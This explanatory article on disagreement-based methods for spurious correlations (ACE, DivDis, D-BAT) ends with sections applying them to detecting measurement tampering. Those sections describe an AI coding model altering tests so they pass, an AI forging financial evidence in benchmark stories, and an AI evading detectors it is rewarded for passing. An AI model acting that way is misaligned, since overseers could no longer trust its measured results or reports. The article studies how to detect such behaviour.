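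*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proposes a loss that removes this error and repeats Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with it. The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the original in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset and model. With domain-adversarial encoders, it reduced the number of violated bounds from 13 to 6. For small values of δ, the bounds from both losses were still violated more often than the theorem allows, and the paper concludes that the assumption "does not always hold in practice".

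The better search also makes some bounds less informative. On three corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the actual error was between 30% and 36%. The original loss gave bounds of 84% to 94%, and the new one gave an uninformative bound of 100% each time.

The same paper also tests deliberate attacks on the classifier, which alter target images so that h makes more errors while the critic still agrees with it. On a newer collection of CIFAR-10 images, small changes to half of the images raised the error from 9.3% to 35.7%, but the bound barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.2% with the original loss and from 28.7% to 28.5% with the new one. Because each attack was run only once, the paper warns against relying on individual results, but across the datasets the bounds underestimated the error more as the share of altered images grew. Rosenfeld and Garg argue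 that real-world labels are not chosen to defeat a classifier, but their argument does not cover cases where someone can choose the inputs.

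## ACE and the detection of tampered measurements

Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is trained to maximize disagreement. ACE, published by Daniels and colleagues in September 2025, requires two heads to disagree on at least a set share of the target inputs. Heads that agree everywhere have a high loss, so the user sees a training problem where DivDis might have shown reassuring agreement. Whether this helps depends on how the user interprets the problem.

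### Choosing where the heads should differ

The mix rate of two concepts is the share of target inputs on which they give different answers. In Example B it is 0.5, because half of the images show an animal on an unusual background. The user of ACE doesn't know the mix rate but sets a lower bound on it. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Both heads classify a batch of labelled source inputs, with the usual penalty for errors.
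2. Both heads classify a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
3. For each target input, ACE computes the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel", which is p1 · (1 − p2), and the probability of the reverse, (1 − p1) · p2. Here p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the heads give to "cow".
4. In each direction, ACE selects the inputs with the highest probability, as many as the lower bound demands.
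5. Training treats the opposite answers as labels for the selected inputs and ignores the other target inputs.

The loss is

source loss + λ × average penalty on the selected inputs,

where λ is a weight. The penalty is −[log p1 + log(1 − p2)] for an input selected as "cow, camel" and −[log(1 − p1) + log p2] for one selected as "camel, cow".

Suppose the first head has begun to rely on the animal and the second on the background, and ACE has to pick one of these four images to treat as "cow, camel".

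| Image | p1 | p2 | Probability of "cow, camel" | Penalty if selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Cow on sand | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Camel on grass | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

ACE selects the image of the cow on sand, and training pushes the first head further towards "cow" and the second towards "camel". The other three images have no effect in this direction. D-BAT would have pushed the heads apart on all four images, including the two where both concepts assign the same label.

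During training, the lower bound starts at 0 and rises steadily, so the heads first separate on the few images where they already differ most. Daniels and colleagues found that this schedule helped a lot when they set a bound of 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but only a little with a bound of 0.1.

ACE probably trains the encoder along with the heads. Daniels and colleagues put two heads on a shared encoder, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and don't mention freezing either one. They gave D-BAT separate encoders because it freezes one model while training the other. That reason would make little sense if the shared encoders were always frozen. If the encoder is trained, an inexpressible concept is as unlikely as it is with DivDis.

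### Which mix rates suit which method

Daniels and colleagues compare diversity objectives by whether they give the true pair of concepts the lowest possible penalty. D-BAT does so only at a mix rate of 1. DivDis does so only when the two concepts are independent, which means a mix rate of 0.5 if each concept splits the target data evenly. ACE does so at any mix rate at or above the lower bound.

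Example B shows why. Its 1,000 target images include 250 cows on sand and 250 camels on grass. With a lower bound of 0.5, split evenly, ACE selects 250 images in each direction, and a perfect animal head and a perfect background head give exactly the answers it requires. With a bound of 0.6, ACE selects 300 in each direction. In at least 50 of each 300, the animal and the background imply the same answer, so ACE penalizes this correct pair of heads.

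The condition applies to each direction separately, which can be a problem on uneven data. In one version of the CelebA photographs, hair colour matches gender in every source image but in only half of the target images. Dark-haired women make up 49% of the target images and blond men only 1%, so even a low bound, split equally between the two directions, would require too many blond men. Daniels and colleagues therefore combine the two directions into one loss on their uneven datasets. They found that this worked better there, while separate losses worked better on even datasets.

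The proof also treats the target data as a whole, but training processes them in batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 target images. If the true mix rate and the lower bound are both 0.1, ACE selects six images per batch, but about 37% of batches contain fewer than six images on which the concepts differ. A careful user would therefore set the bound somewhat below the rate they expect.

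A minimal penalty for the true pair doesn't mean training will find that pair, because other pairs may do equally well. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training, which has no diversity objective, trivially passes the same test.

### Results on the benchmarks

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets with a complete spurious correlation and varied the mix rate of the target data from 0.1 to 1. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its lower bound on the mix rate was valid and fairly close to the true rate. The other two methods were sensitive to changes in the mix rate, as the theory predicts.

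They also used the original Waterbirds data, in which a few source images break the correlation. They measured how well the two heads identified both the bird and the background.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
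| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With a bound of 0.5, ACE's lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is too small to mean much, since DivDis varied by about 8 points between runs. ACE has a clear lead of almost 18 points on the background. A person has a better question to answer when both heads compute recognizable concepts. But the choice of bound mattered more than the choice between ACE and DivDis. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower, barely above that of ordinary training.

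### Reading the mix rate from the validation loss

Since the bound matters so much, Daniels and colleagues propose a way to choose it without target labels. They train ACE with a range of lower bounds and record the total loss on held-out source and target inputs. In theory, this validation loss stays roughly level until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rises. The user picks the highest bound before the loss rises much.

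The signal was very strong on artificial image datasets and moderately strong on realistic ones. Daniels and colleagues set their cutoff for "much" at 20% of the range in validation loss, which they call somewhat ad hoc. They chose it knowing the true mix rates and the test results. The procedure also takes many training runs.

For a given bound, total validation loss also predicted ACE's accuracy on target data almost perfectly. Source loss alone was misleading, because lower source loss tended to go with higher test error. Lee and colleagues had suggested tuning DivDis on source data, but Daniels and colleagues found almost no relation between DivDis's source loss and its test error, as expected when the spurious correlation is complete.

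### What the signal would show in Example B

ACE makes it harder for a user to overlook a failed search. If both heads give a selected input the same label, at least one of them gives the demanded answer a probability below 50%, so the penalty is at least 0.69. When the bound is positive, widespread agreement therefore raises the loss. But Daniels and colleagues interpret a rise in the loss as a sign that the bound is above the true mix rate, and a concept that can't be expressed would cause the same rise.

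Daniels and colleagues did not test such a case, so what follows is calculated from their loss. With the frozen encoder of Example B, the heads do best when one classifies by background and the other gives every image a 50% chance of being a cow, an outcome already seen with DivDis. The second head has a source loss of 0.69 and adds a penalty of 0.69 on each selected image, for a total of 1.39.

The next table compares this with two other situations. In the first, the encoder keeps both features. In the last, it also keeps both, but all the target images show cows on grass or camels on sand, so there is no ambiguity to find. Each figure is the lowest loss any pair of heads can reach with λ = 1 and an even split between the two directions.

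| Lower bound | Both features kept, true mix rate 0.5 | Only background kept, true mix rate 0.5 | Both features kept, true mix rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The last two columns are the same. In both, the loss jumps at the first positive bound, so a user who followed the rule would conclude that the mix rate is close to 0. That conclusion is correct when the target data contain no unusual images, but wrong about half of the images when the encoder has lost the information about the animal. The validation loss shows how much disagreement the heads can express, which equals the mix rate only if they can express both concepts.

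A user whose lowest bound was 0.1 would see a flat line in both cases and learn nothing from comparing the bounds. They could still tell from the level of the loss that the heads had not found two clean concepts, but not why.

Real encoders keep thousands of features, which can produce the opposite error. Heads that do well on the source data may disagree because of unrelated features, which Daniels and colleagues list as a basic limitation. The heads could then meet the bound and keep the loss low even though neither had learned the intended concept.

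### Measurements that an AI system can tamper with

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to a problem in supervising AI systems. People often can't see directly whether a system has done a task well, so they rely on measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. Measurement tampering means interfering with several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that they pass.

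Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets for studying measurement tampering in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), and Daniels and colleagues used two of them.

- **Diamond in a Vault** consists of short computer programs that act on a list, the "vault", which at first contains a diamond. A robber and a protector each take a few actions. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example of tampering, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected answers.
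- **Generated Stories** consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI system with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records. GPT-4 also judges whether the money is really there. In some stories, the AI system forges the evidence.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the actions are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and an untrusted part, where tampering sometimes occurs. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad.

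The trusted examples are the source data, and the untrusted examples are the target data. The intended concept is "the outcome is good", and the rival concept is "all the measurements are positive". The two concepts match on every trusted example, so the spurious correlation is complete. On untrusted examples they differ mainly on the fake positives, which are roughly 10% of the total. ACE should ideally produce one head for the true outcome and one for the measured outcome.

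This pair resembles one from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the original framing as contrasting a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. Both would give the same answers wherever the judge's evidence is reliable.

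Telling the two heads apart requires no labeled target examples. In these datasets, tampering makes a bad outcome look good and almost never the reverse. Daniels and colleagues therefore ask for disagreement in only one direction, and the head that predicts "bad" on the selected examples is meant to track the true outcome.

### Results on the two datasets

The metric for this task is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake positive. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

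The best method on both datasets was a probe for evidence of tampering, one of Roger and colleagues' own techniques. The probe is a new linear head on a language model trained to predict the measurements. It learns to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict each other. For example, if someone hacks only one of two security cameras, the footage no longer matches. The probe is trained on such failed attempts to recognize successful ones.

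| | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, as tested by Daniels and colleagues | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Probe, as tested by Roger and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | within 0.01 of the probe | below the probe, well above the simple baselines |
| DivDis | below ACE, above the simple baselines | well below ACE, above the simple baselines |

The two simple baselines were a head trained only on the trusted examples and a head that predicts whether all the measurements are positive. Daniels and colleagues suspect the probe's higher scores in their tests come from small differences in how they trained the measurement predictor, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

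ACE did well given that it did not use the measurements on untrusted examples, which the probe depends on. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE may be useful against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of a failed tampering attempt, since the probe would then have nothing to learn from. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a forum post that accompanies the datasets, also calls the probe "not a robust technique" but says it should be useful in practice.

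A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still make many errors. Suppose the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector's threshold rejects 5% of the real positives. A detector with an AUROC of 0.985 would then accept about 8% of the fake positives, and one with an AUROC of 0.961 would accept about 20%.

A good ranking also doesn't establish that a head has learned the true outcome. Roger and colleagues tested a "dirtiness" probe, which learns to tell trusted positive examples from untrusted ones and relies on fake positives being stranger than the other untrusted examples. It beat the simple baselines on both datasets, though it wasn't designed to detect the outcome. ACE's second head could be doing something similar, since it has to label a tenth of the untrusted examples "bad" and the oddest ones are easy to pick out. Daniels and colleagues raise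 a related concern that, because all the untrusted examples are harder than the trusted ones, the heads may disagree on examples where the true and measured outcomes are the same. They suggest combining ACE with methods that make the features of trusted and untrusted examples more alike. However, encoders trained this way caused most of the failures of Rosenfeld and Garg's bound.

### Two heads that both trust the measurements

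The heads' agreement would give false assurance here if both had learned to predict the measurements, because both would then label every fake positive as good. In the training data of Diamond in a Vault, 40% of the untrusted examples are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so 20% of the examples that both heads label good would be fake. In Generated Stories, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake positives, so 45% would be fake.

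The published results don't show this happening. ACE's high AUROC means its second head usually separated real from fake positives, whereas heads that only predicted the measurements would have ranked them little better than chance. The datasets also made success more likely, because Roger and colleagues designed them so that a language model could learn the true outcome. They checked this by training heads on the true labels, much like the diagnostic test described earlier, and on Generated Stories the resulting head was almost perfect.

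Of the four datasets, Function Correctness comes closest to an inexpressible concept. The task is to judge from a program's description, its code and a few test cases whether the program is correct. Even heads trained on the true labels did poorly, and none of Roger and colleagues' techniques beat the simplest baselines. The model may have been too small to determine whether the programs were correct. Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE on this dataset, which leaves open how ACE's validation loss behaves when the features barely contain the intended concept.

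There is some reason to expect that larger models usually contain the relevant knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that linear directions in their features carry information about truth. It concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. If so, false assurance would more often come from a failure to find that knowledge, which a better method could fix.

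### When nobody can label the target data

In the earlier examples, a person could expose a false agreement by labelling a few target inputs on which the heads agree. This isn't possible with measurement tampering, because, as Roger and colleagues stress, people can't simply find the true outcome for a sample of the untrusted examples when they don't understand those cases. The researchers had true labels for evaluation only because they built the data themselves.

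More trusted examples would not replace those labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses a related setting, in which a learner has labelled data from several environments and looks for features that predict the label in all of them. A quantity γ measures how differently the environments disturb the spurious correlation. If γ is 0, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the environments vary in enough different ways, identifying them becomes possible, and in one structured case the amount of data needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Ten trusted datasets without any tampering would be like environments with a γ of 0, so a single dataset with a few tampering attempts that people had caught and understood could be more useful than all ten.

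A real AI system could also make detection harder than on these benchmarks. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and did not train any system to evade the detectors. A system rewarded for passing a detector might find forms of tampering that both heads miss. In a comment on the forum post, a reviewer also doubts that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they will want AI systems to do. Without such measurements, the probe would lack evidence of failed tampering, and ACE would lack the trusted labels it learns from.
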